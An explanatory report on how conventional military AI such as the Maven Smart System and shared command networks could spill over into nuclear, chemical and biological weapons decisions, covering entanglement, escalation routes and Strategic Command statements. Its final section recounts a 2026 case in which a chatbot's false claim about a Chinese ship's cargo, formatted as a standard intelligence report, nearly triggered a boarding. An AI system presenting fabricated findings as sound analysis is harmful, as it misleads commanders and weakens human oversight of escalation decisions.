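# Spillover of conventional military AI into nuclear, chemical and biological weapons use

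## What does spillover mean, and which weapons and systems are involved?

Conventional military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for intelligence, targeting, planning or weapon guidance in operations that involve no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Spillover is any way in which this AI makes the use of those weapons easier or more likely. Writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer found that researchers had done relatively little work on how AI outside nuclear systems affects the risk of nuclear use. Yet all nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI.

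AI built for nuclear forces from the start does not count as spillover. One example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

The term AI covers many techniques. In a background paper on AI and nuclear weapons, SIPRI (2024) distinguishes rule-based systems, which follow a developer's instructions, from machine learning, in which software finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data and applies them to new cases. Rule-based systems are predictable and easy to inspect, and parts of the American and Soviet nuclear command systems ran on them during the Cold War. Machine learning can handle much messier data, such as drone video or intercepted speech, but its users often cannot see why it produced a given answer. It includes large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary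 language.

### What conventional military AI does

Much of this software supports human decisions rather than firing weapons. It works inside decision-support systems, which describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action to a human who decides. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) divides these uses into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, is an example of all three. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works in some detail.

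The descriptive part gathers and displays information. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed Maven data from 179 sources, including satellites, drones and radar. Computer-vision models search the live video for likely targets and draw a yellow box around each one, and analysts then confirm or reject the label.

AI can be used to predict what comes next as well as to identify what is already there. A former chief technology officer for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns across thousands of detections. Chernavskikh and Palayer are sceptical that AI can interpret intent. They argue that software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because physical laws govern its flight, but that a government's resolve or plans leave few observable traces. Part of this limit comes from the data, so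 a better model does not automatically remove it.

Prescriptive functions propose what to do. Maven can compare the aircraft and weapons near a target by time to strike, distance and fuel, rank them, and let the user order the attack from the same screen. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a typical sequence. The system presents a ranked target list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, then asks for new ones when fresh intelligence suggests that the target is about to move. A human authorises every step, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it" and that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover them.

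The US military now uses AI on a large scale in combat. During the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says is ten times as many as they could have struck before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, over 2,000 of them connected with command and control. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had employed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

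Autonomy in weapons is the other large use. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman et al., 2020) defines autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out tasks without human input. A familiar example is the loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive at. Operators usually approve these attacks, but Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces use some loitering munitions that complete the last stage of an attack without approval. Specialists describe the human's role in terms of a decision loop. A person in the loop authorises each attack, a person on the loop supervises and has a limited time to veto, and a system with its human off the loop finds and attacks targets alone. Bode warns that a person in the loop can give final approval but have little influence on anything that led up to it.

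### What nuclear and conventional forces share

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that some estimates put the United States' NC3 at 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. It must meet the competing demands that a launch order from the President always gets through and that no weapon ever goes off without one.

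*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions the Pentagon assigns to NC3: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction (carrying out or halting nuclear orders) and force management (training, deployment and upkeep). Situation monitoring relies on dedicated warning sensors, but also on field commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources, which conventional AI now sorts and summarises. AI used in ordinary intelligence work can therefore already influence nuclear decisions, even if no one has installed AI in a launch system.

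Entanglement is the sharing of delivery systems, sensors, networks or bases between nuclear and conventional forces. The American political scientist John Steinbruner seems to have been the first to use the word in this sense, in 2000. US early-warning satellites are the standard example, since they detect nuclear and non-nuclear missile launches alike. Acton (2019), in *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?*, traces how that could go wrong:

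1. Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe during a war that has so far been entirely non-nuclear.
2. The satellites see the launches and trigger American missile defences, which intercept many of the missiles.
3. Russia attacks the satellites in order to weaken those defences.
4. The United States has now lost part of its ability to see a nuclear attack coming, and may conclude that one is on its way.

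Neither side in this story wanted a nuclear war or took a step it regarded as nuclear. But the United States had threatened in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review to answer attacks on such command and warning systems with nuclear weapons (Acton, Zhao and Li, *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement*, 2018).

Weapons can also be entangled through dual-capable systems, which are missiles, aircraft or other delivery systems that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional weapon. Russia's Iskander launches short-range ballistic and cruise missiles with either kind of warhead, and China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that accepts both. A vision model used for targeting may therefore identify an Iskander launcher correctly without showing whether its warheads are nuclear. Bases can add to the confusion because some American and Russian ports host both submarines that carry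 nuclear weapons and submarines that do not.

Governments could in principle separate their nuclear and conventional forces, but they would have to buy more satellites. Acton and his co-authors also suggest that China may prefer to keep the forces mixed because this makes an enemy hesitate to attack its conventional missiles. American policy may also be moving away from separation, since the Congressional Research Service reports that defence officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems.

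Counterforce means attacking an adversary's military forces, and in this report mainly its nuclear forces and their command. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. States protect it by hiding or moving the weapons. For example, the United States keeps ballistic missile submarines at sea and relays orders to them through specially equipped E-6B aircraft. If a counterforce attack looks likely to succeed, a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them early. Strategic stability is the usual name for the opposite condition, in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first.

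Conventional weapons can carry out counterforce strikes. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to hit Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. AI-enabled conventional weapons have therefore already reached nuclear-related targets. No one has used a nuclear weapon in the war, so such attacks do not automatically lead to nuclear use.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

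Nuclear escalation occurs when a conventional conflict grows past a threshold that at least one side regards as critical and ends in the use of nuclear weapons. Analysts usually distinguish three kinds.

Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. For example, a government about to lose a conventional war might fire a nuclear weapon to stop an offensive or frighten its opponent into a settlement.

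Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately and crosses the other side's threshold without expecting to. Russia's attack on the satellites in Acton's scenario is an example. Thresholds are easy to misjudge because they differ from country to country. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, whereas Russia and the United States reserve the right to use them in response to some non-nuclear threats.

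Accidental escalation comes from mistaken or unauthorised actions, such as a launch in response to a false alarm. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report a warning of nuclear attack that turned out to be false.

Some cases are partly inadvertent and partly accidental. American forces might, for example, attack what they take to be conventional Chinese missiles and destroy similar-looking nuclear ones. They would have meant to strike but misidentified the target. AI makes such cases more important because a mislabeled image can direct a deliberate attack at the wrong target.

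### Reuse, influence and provocation

Spillover can happen by three routes, and they call for different remedies.

Reuse means applying a conventional military tool, dataset or vehicle to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A model that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images produces the same output whether the planner intends to assign a conventional or a nuclear weapon to them. A drone that carries explosives to a field might carry a chemical or biological agent instead. Reuse does not require the software to malfunction. A person or an organisation chooses the new purpose, or drifts into it because the tool is already available.

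Influence means that the output of AI used for conventional military work shapes a decision about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. For example, an analyst's system might report that an adversary is dispersing its missiles, and that report might pass through a summary and a briefing to a president or a general. The recipient may not know that a machine drew the inference, or how uncertain the inference was. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that decision-support systems raise nuclear risk more by making it harder for humans to exercise judgement than by removing them from the decision. The causes they identify are automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and to miss what it fails to flag), opaque reasoning and lack of time. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have promised that humans will decide on nuclear use, but that promise does not address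 these problems.

Provocation means that AI-assisted conventional operations push an adversary towards using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The AI can have this effect by working as intended. If it lets one state find and hit hidden launchers quickly, the state that owns them may decide that waiting is too dangerous. States may also react before a rival has such a capability. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a rival's investment in AI, even for non-nuclear purposes, could be enough to make a state doubt its future second-strike capability and adopt riskier policies. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine may reflect such concern, since it explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify a nuclear response. But Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone setting off a nuclear war. They thought political tension, poor communication and unclear signals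 would matter at least as much.

The routes do not correspond one-to-one with the kinds of escalation. A state may provoke its adversary inadvertently, but the adversary that responds with a nuclear weapon does so deliberately. Influence can lead to any of the three kinds of escalation. The route does determine which barriers might work. Separate networks and locked-down software can hinder reuse. They are less effective against influence, because a person can carry a machine's conclusion from one network to another in a memo, and they do nothing to prevent provocation, which depends on how the other side perceives a state's actions.

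### Why chemical and biological weapons need a different rule

Nine states hold nuclear weapons, and all of them say so openly except Israel, which neither confirms nor denies its arsenal. All nine continually train crews and plan for nuclear war, and none has joined the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. Keeping AI entirely separate from nuclear weapons is hardly feasible, because the armed forces that use AI to plan conventional operations also have nuclear duties, and older forms of AI have been used in nuclear warning for decades. The practical debate is about which tasks AI may take on, how close to a launch decision its output may come, and who must check it.

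Chemical and biological weapons have no such accepted place. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid their members to develop, produce or stockpile them, and nearly every state belongs to both. A military that obeys these treaties has no chemical strike plan for software to improve and no biological counterpart to NC3, so states have no acceptable degree of integration to negotiate. AI should be kept out of work on these weapons entirely, though an army may lawfully use it for protection, such as detecting a nerve agent or planning a decontamination.

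States do break the bans on chemical and biological weapons, as Syria did when it used chlorine after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and armed groups never signed them. Reuse is therefore the most direct concern for these weapons. A state or armed group could take a drone, targeting tool or planning model built for conventional war and use it in a chemical or biological attack.

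## How do conventional AI tools reach nuclear planning?

Whether conventional AI tools reach nuclear planning depends on how much nuclear planners share with the rest of the armed forces. If both use the same software, data, networks, staff and contracts, a tool the military bought for conventional war can end up in nuclear work even if nobody meant to build AI for it. Almost all the public evidence comes from the United States. There is good evidence on shared networks and data, but much less on whether nuclear planners use the same AI software as conventional forces.

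### Maven and its users

The Maven Smart System is the obvious candidate for reuse because the Pentagon is making it standard equipment. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to spot threats automatically in drone video. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, explained to Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that good vision models achieved little while analysts still had to work with PowerPoint slides and eight disconnected screens. Maven therefore puts detection, planning and strike orders into one program. Stanley said in March 2026 that this work used to take "about eight or nine systems", according to CSIS. By September the estimate was "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A platform built on Maven is replacing one of these older systems, the Common Operations Picture, which is the shared display at US European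 Command.

The number of Maven users has grown very quickly. In 2024 Palantir won a contract to extend it to thousands of people at five combatant commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). Combatant commands are the joint headquarters that direct US forces in a region, such as the Middle East, or for a task, such as nuclear deterrence. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to every command in the service (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Its uses have also widened to include logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

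US Strategic Command directs American nuclear forces and the network that controls them. It is unclear whether it uses Maven. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the software is in "every combatant command, or regional theater". Strategic Command is a combatant command but has no regional theatre, so the phrase may or may not include it. The official whom Harper quoted said in September that the Pentagon was spreading Maven "to all the commands". Neither account names Strategic Command. Some of its staff probably have access, but that is an inference, and access would not show that they use Maven to plan nuclear strikes.

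Maven can affect a nuclear decision without going through Strategic Command. Stanley told Congress that it gives one shared display to everyone from the front-line operator to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President. In a conventional war close to turning nuclear, the President could therefore be looking at a picture of the battlefield that conventional AI had helped assemble. Maven would then be influencing the President's decision more than being reused for nuclear planning.

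NATO bought its own version, MSS NATO, in March 2025. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) describes a plan to bring it into use within 30 days at Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. The software had reached full operational capability by August 2026, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). A NATO press release quoted by Janes lists the software's purposes as intelligence fusion, targeting, battlespace awareness, planning and faster decisions. The list does not include nuclear planning, but three NATO members have nuclear weapons, and in a crisis their governments would presumably pay attention to what NATO's headquarters reported. Janes also quotes Vice Admiral Morley as saying that NATO was still "at the foothills of understanding" what the system could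 do and needed to be careful about how data goes in and comes out.

### Shared networks and data

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is a Pentagon project, dating from 2019, to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services so that information collected by one service can quickly reach another. The Pentagon later renamed it Combined JADC2 (CJADC2) to include allies. Maven is now a core part of the project, and the 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network, to deliver CJADC2.

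American nuclear command used to be more separate from conventional systems. In July 2024 Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who was responsible for nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, described the change in an interview covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can JADC2 Help the Air Force Build a New Nuclear Command*. When Gebara was a lieutenant, the Air Force had "a completely separate NC3 system". It could put an expensive satellite into a high orbit and not worry about it, because no enemy could reach it. Enemies now can, so Gebara wants nuclear command to benefit from the work on JADC2, which offers many alternative routes for a message if one fails.

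It is sensible for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to share links with Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). A nuclear order is harder to block if it can travel over many links instead of depending on a handful of satellites, and a President who can still reach the nuclear forces has less reason to use them early. Pentagon budget documents accordingly require that JADC2 and NC3 be "developed in synchronization", and the Air Force planned to spend about $68 million on research into commercial technology for NC3. The two projects may also share satellites. The Space Development Agency is building the low-orbit satellites meant to carry much of JADC2's traffic, and it intends some of its satellites for missile warning and tracking, which could also contribute to NC3.

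The US Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, found in 2015 that some nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems serve only the nuclear mission, but most also support conventional missions. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), who cite this finding in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to spread through these shared systems. One example is a Navy data link, still in development, that will pass intelligence and command information between ships, aircraft and drones. They predict that its next version will use AI to combine sensor data, but they infer this from Pentagon statements, and the manufacturer does not mention AI.

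A shared link can carry a message without any model processing it, so the link alone does not put AI into nuclear command. Shared data, however, can include a model's output. If a vision model has labelled an object in a satellite image as a missile launcher, people who have never used Maven can receive the label with the image.

The Pentagon is working to make data easier to share. Stanley told Congress about projects to break down barriers between data held under Title 10 and Title 50, the parts of American law that deal mainly with military operations and intelligence. The War Data Platform is meant to be the "single source of truth" for both. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, asked for much the same thing on behalf of the nuclear forces in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (Cotton, 2024). He wanted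 data owners to treat their data as a communal asset of the whole government, because no combatant command would fight alone in a future war. He also warned that leaders without common, trusted data might receive contradictory information.

That warning is a fair objection to keeping nuclear and conventional data apart, because two headquarters working from different pictures of the same war could misjudge it badly. If they share one picture, however, an error in it reaches everyone at once, and there is no second picture to check it against. Separate networks are one proposed remedy, but they would give up some of the benefits that Gebara and Cotton want.

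### Shared staff and contracts

People can carry a tool, or the habit of relying on it, from conventional work to nuclear work. Staff at Strategic Command's Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations Center, for example, do both. The centre coordinates how US forces use and defend the radio frequencies on which communications, sensors and jamming depend. In *The Triad* (2026), U.S. Strategic Command's magazine about the nuclear forces, the centre's director explains that it serves the whole defence department, not only nuclear operations. The director also wants spectrum operations integrated with nuclear weapons and with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The article does not report that AI tools have moved between these duties, but at this centre they easily could.

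The Air Force runs the land-based missiles and the bombers, and some of its fighters can carry both conventional and nuclear weapons. Gebara said that three quarters of NC3 systems are in the Department of the Air Force. General-purpose AI tools are also available across the armed forces. By May 2026, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's official platform for commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users and over 60,000 deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Stanley did not break these figures down by command, so it is unknown how many of those users work on nuclear forces.

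Existing contracts make AI tools easier to reuse. In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The Marine Corps had already bought a licence for the entire service in 2025. With such arrangements, a headquarters that wants to try Maven for a new purpose does not have to find a supplier or justify a separate purchase. It still needs security approval before it can run software on a classified network, and in 2024 Cotton complained about how long Strategic Command had to wait for this. That delay may have hindered the use of AI tools in nuclear work more than any policy on AI.

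### What Strategic Command has said about AI

Cotton's 2024 speech is the clearest official argument for using AI to help integrate conventional and nuclear forces. Cotton argued that superior AI and information technology would allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities" and so strengthen deterrence. Strategic Command was also developing AI decision-support tools that would leave humans in charge, and Cotton insisted that AI must never make the decisions itself.

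A month later Cotton gave a more concrete account, which TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes. If the President asked how to carry out an instruction, Cotton wanted to offer options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He said AI could save time on intelligence products and on tracking the status of forces. He also said Strategic Command did not have, and never would have, anything like the WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

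Maven already performs most of these tasks for conventional commanders. Cotton did not say that Maven would perform them for nuclear forces, and Strategic Command could commission a separate system. But reuse is plausible because planners need the locations of friendly forces and a summary of the latest intelligence in both conventional and nuclear war.

Cotton also saw a risk here, and in the same 2024 speech he called for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes" and into the cascading effects and unexpected behaviour of AI models. Indirect integration is close to what spillover means for nuclear weapons.

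Strategic Command's formal statement to Congress in 2025 went a little further than the speech. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes a passage about opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). In it, Strategic Command promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to some of the work done before the President decides. But Strategic Command does not specify which actions are critical, and an intelligence summary written days earlier for a conventional commander might not qualify.

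GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports an August 2026 speech in which Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, said he expects AI to flag signs of change before a human analyst would, and to supply decision-support and wargaming tools at the strategic level. He repeated that AI would not replace humans for key decisions. He also admitted that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in bringing in new technology, since programs often fail to mature and intelligence is not shared beyond individual agencies and commands. Breaking Defense's *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that he warned in the same speech that adversaries could use advanced AI for targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks". Moscow or Beijing would have the same concern about American targeting.

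### Where a conventional tool could enter

Saltini and colleagues divide the parts of NC3 most relevant to AI into strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting. Warning feeds decision support, and both feed targeting. Much of NC3 is secret, so the researchers infer some present and future uses of AI from open sources.

**Strategic warning** means detecting and assessing a possible nuclear attack. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch, ground radars track objects in flight, and aircraft fill gaps in coverage. Software raises an alert when the data crosses a preset threshold, and in the American system at least two independent kinds of sensor must detect the threat. Officers at a command centre then review the evidence. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing technology as semi-automated.

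A conventional tool could enter when someone combines this data with other information. The nearest documented case is Pathfinder, a program at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the continent. Mishra and Reiner report that Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems, into one picture. Combining data this way can help reject false alarms, but it could also weaken the rule about two independent sensors if the same faulty software interprets both.

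Conventional AI tools can also reach nuclear planning through intelligence. Strategic warning covers unusual activity by an adversary's forces as well as missiles in flight, and a conventional system may be the first to report that activity. For example, a vision model could count more missile launchers than usual outside a base. The two-sensor rule offers little protection here because it governs alerts about a detected attack, while an analyst's report that an enemy seems to be preparing one goes through a different channel.

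**Decision support** shows commanders the situation and possible responses. Existing software calculates where and when a missile will land, tracks which nuclear forces are ready, and presents options with their consequences. Other software composes the coded order once a human has decided. Maven's equivalents are its shared map, language-model assistants and ranking of possible courses of action. The map would be the easiest to reuse because it needs little change. Maven's recommendations would transfer less well because a nuclear planner must also consider explosive yield, fallout and how the other side will respond.

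Conventional AI tools could also reach nuclear planning through communications. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and land-based missiles, told a conference in 2025 that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for an order from the President to the forces that would carry it out. A human operator cannot do this when signals are going in many directions and an enemy has compromised some of them. Militaries face the same routing problem in making conventional networks resilient, so a solution developed for one might well serve the other. Neuman said a human should stay involved because AI is only as good as its data, and corrupted data might go unnoticed.

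**Adaptive targeting** means updating and reordering targets as new intelligence arrives. Older nuclear planning relied on fixed flight profiles and strike options worked out in advance. AI software could instead keep generating and ranking alternatives. Saltini and colleagues consider this a vital but secondary use of AI in NC3, after warning and decision support.

Conventional AI tools would probably reach nuclear planning through the target database. If a model built for conventional operations records the position of a mobile missile launcher, nuclear planners might want to add that position to their own target list. A routine data transfer would be enough, with no need to install a new model at Strategic Command. This is the most direct form of nuclear reuse, but it is not publicly known whether American planners do it now.

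### How much of this is happening?

Scharre and Depp (2026), two specialists who have long taken the risk of AI in nuclear planning seriously, provide the best evidence that an AI takeover of such planning is not imminent. In June 2026 they judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as using AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

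Gebara predicted "a lot less automation" in nuclear command than in JADC2, the Pentagon's project to connect its conventional forces. Mishra and Reiner describe the AI now entering nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as narrow, meaning that each program does one specific job, such as predicting equipment failures or detecting anomalies, and cannot apply what it has learned to another field. JADC2 does not yet connect the conventional forces, so it cannot easily carry their tools into the nuclear forces. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the project and that the services were duplicating one another's work.

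Mishra and Reiner see integration gaining momentum. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly, they note, but by 2025 Strategic Command was openly asking for it. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI is already under way. They base this partly on agreements between AI companies and American nuclear weapons laboratories, which are weak evidence. The declared purposes of those agreements include research on nuclear security and tests of the models' knowledge of nuclear weapons, and evaluating a model does not mean connecting it to a command system.

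Scharre and Depp's judgement is more persuasive on the present state of AI built for nuclear use, but less reassuring about spillover. The Pentagon is adopting AI fastest in planning, intelligence analysis and operations, and nuclear planners draw information from all three. A low priority for nuclear AI could even make reuse more likely, since a command that lacks money for its own tools has more reason to borrow conventional ones.

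### China, Russia, Britain and France

Much less is public about the other countries. Saltini and colleagues describe China's nuclear command system as simpler than the American one and free of Cold War equipment, which should let China introduce modern technology faster. This suggests that China has an opportunity to move a conventional AI tool into nuclear planning, but doesn't show that it has done so. China also mixes conventional and nuclear missiles, which would make shared targeting or tracking software convenient, but any such sharing is also an inference.

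Russia resembles the United States more closely, with a vast, ageing network that links hundreds of sites and serves a single decision-maker. It also needs to modernise this network without switching it off. Russia therefore has similar opportunities to use AI and similar reasons for caution, but these similarities are not evidence that it reuses conventional AI tools.

heise online's *Palantir* reports that the British military has a partnership with Palantir worth up to £1.5 billion, under which it will use AI for decision-making and targeting that the company has already tested in Ukraine. Britain also belongs to NATO's military command, which uses Maven. Any link between either system and the planning of British nuclear strikes is speculation. There is even less public evidence for France. It may encounter Maven in NATO operations, but that isn't evidence of how it plans for its own nuclear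 forces.

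## How can an AI error in ordinary intelligence work start a crisis between nuclear powers?

The clearest public example of the influence route comes from the war with Iran. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly described its cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The error came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. As far as the reporting shows, no nuclear planner or nuclear network was involved. An analyst was doing routine intelligence work in a conventional war, and the result could have set the United States against another nuclear power.

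### From a chatbot to a boarding party

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which is responsible for US commando forces. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, retells CNN's account, which runs as follows:

1. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined open sources, which anyone can read, with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals.
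3. Its answer wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report.
5. The report circulated within the military, which began preparing to intercept the ship.
6. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
7. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and halted the operation.

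The officials made this check only shortly before the planned boarding. Until then, they apparently did not know that AI had helped produce the report, according to CNN's article as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the chatbot's answer a hallucination, meaning plausible output that a language model makes up. The chatbot may instead have misread a real entry, since many industrial goods, such as pumps, valves and special steels, have both nuclear and ordinary uses.

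The whole account rests on anonymous sources, and some details have more support than others. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other person said planes were in the air. Most later coverage repeated that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", but both phrases come from a single source.

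No official has confirmed or denied the story in the coverage that followed. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and did not specify where it was going. Keating points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that CNN's report also leaves unclear exactly how the analyst used AI and how the officials discovered the error.

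CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If the analyst put secret intelligence into a commercial chatbot, stricter enforcement of existing security rules might have prevented the episode. But the analyst may have broken no rule if the chatbot was an approved government system.

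### Why the error got so far

Keating calls the ship incident a textbook example of automation bias, which means trusting a machine's output without checking it. The label probably fits the analyst, who passed on a serious finding without noticing it was false.

It fits the commanders less well, because they seem to have thought they were reading a colleague's work. The format misled them, and Schuler observes that it apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Writing a standard intelligence report used to take training and effort, so the format was some evidence that a trained person had thought about the contents. A language model can now produce the same format in seconds, regardless of the quality of the analysis.

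The mixture of sources probably made the weakness harder to see. Readers trust secret intercepts and may assume that they support the main finding, even when it came from a website or had no source. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their data was. Schneider said that with AI it is easier to be confident and there is "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from".

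People can also defer to a machine when they know they are dealing with one. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that Israel used early in the Gaza war to identify suspected Hamas members as targets. Soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, although there was evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. So telling commanders that AI helped write a report would remove one cause of the problem in the ship case, but it might not make them check the report.

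A year before the ship story broke, John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) that language models are an underestimated part of the risk because they seem so remote from nuclear weapons. An analyst may use one for an unrelated purpose, and its output may then feed into a broader assessment that nuclear planners read, "sometimes without explicit attribution".

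Shanahan also expects automation bias to get worse in a crisis, when people are rushed, stressed and looking at ambiguous evidence, and he expects adversaries to exploit it. The ship case suggests that if a chatbot draws on open sources, someone who wants to provoke a clash between the United States and China could plant a false shipping document where the chatbot will find it. Nothing suggests that anyone did this in 2026.

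### What a flag on one ship is worth

Even a fairly accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose 1 ship in 2,000 carries nuclear weapons components, and a tool flags 90% of those ships and 2% of the rest. These figures are invented because no one has published error rates for the chatbot, but they are not especially pessimistic about its accuracy.

Out of 2,000 ships, the tool will probably flag the one guilty ship. It will also flag about 40 innocent ones, so a flagged ship has only about a 2% chance of being guilty. A commander who hears that the tool catches 90% of guilty ships could easily think the chance is 90%. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, because the commander ignores how rare guilty ships are.

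Before the flag, the odds that a ship is guilty are 1 to 1,999. A guilty ship is 45 times as likely as an innocent one to be flagged (90% divided by 2%), so the flag raises the odds to 45 to 1,999, a probability of 2.2%. If a second, independent check with the same error rates is also positive, it multiplies the odds by 45 again, to 2,025 to 1,999, or slightly better than even.

A second check is useful mainly when it is independent of the first, meaning that a mistake in one does not make the same mistake in the other more likely. An inspector's record of what dockworkers loaded onto the ship might qualify. A report that another office writes from the chatbot's output does not, because it will repeat the chatbot's claim about the ship whether or not that claim is true. It therefore gives the commander no further reason to believe the claim. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting.

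Many real checks are only partly independent. Two analysts might use different software but read the same ambiguous manifest, so the second repeats half of the first's false alarms. The table shows how much each kind of confirmation helps when 100 of 200,000 ships are guilty.

| Evidence against the ship | Guilty ships | Innocent ships | Chance that the ship is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 90 | 3,998 | 2.2% |
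| One flag and a second report from the same output | 90 | 3,998 | 2.2% |
| One flag and a second check that repeats half of its false alarms | 81 | 1,999 | 3.9% |
| One flag and an independent check | 81 | 80 | 50% |

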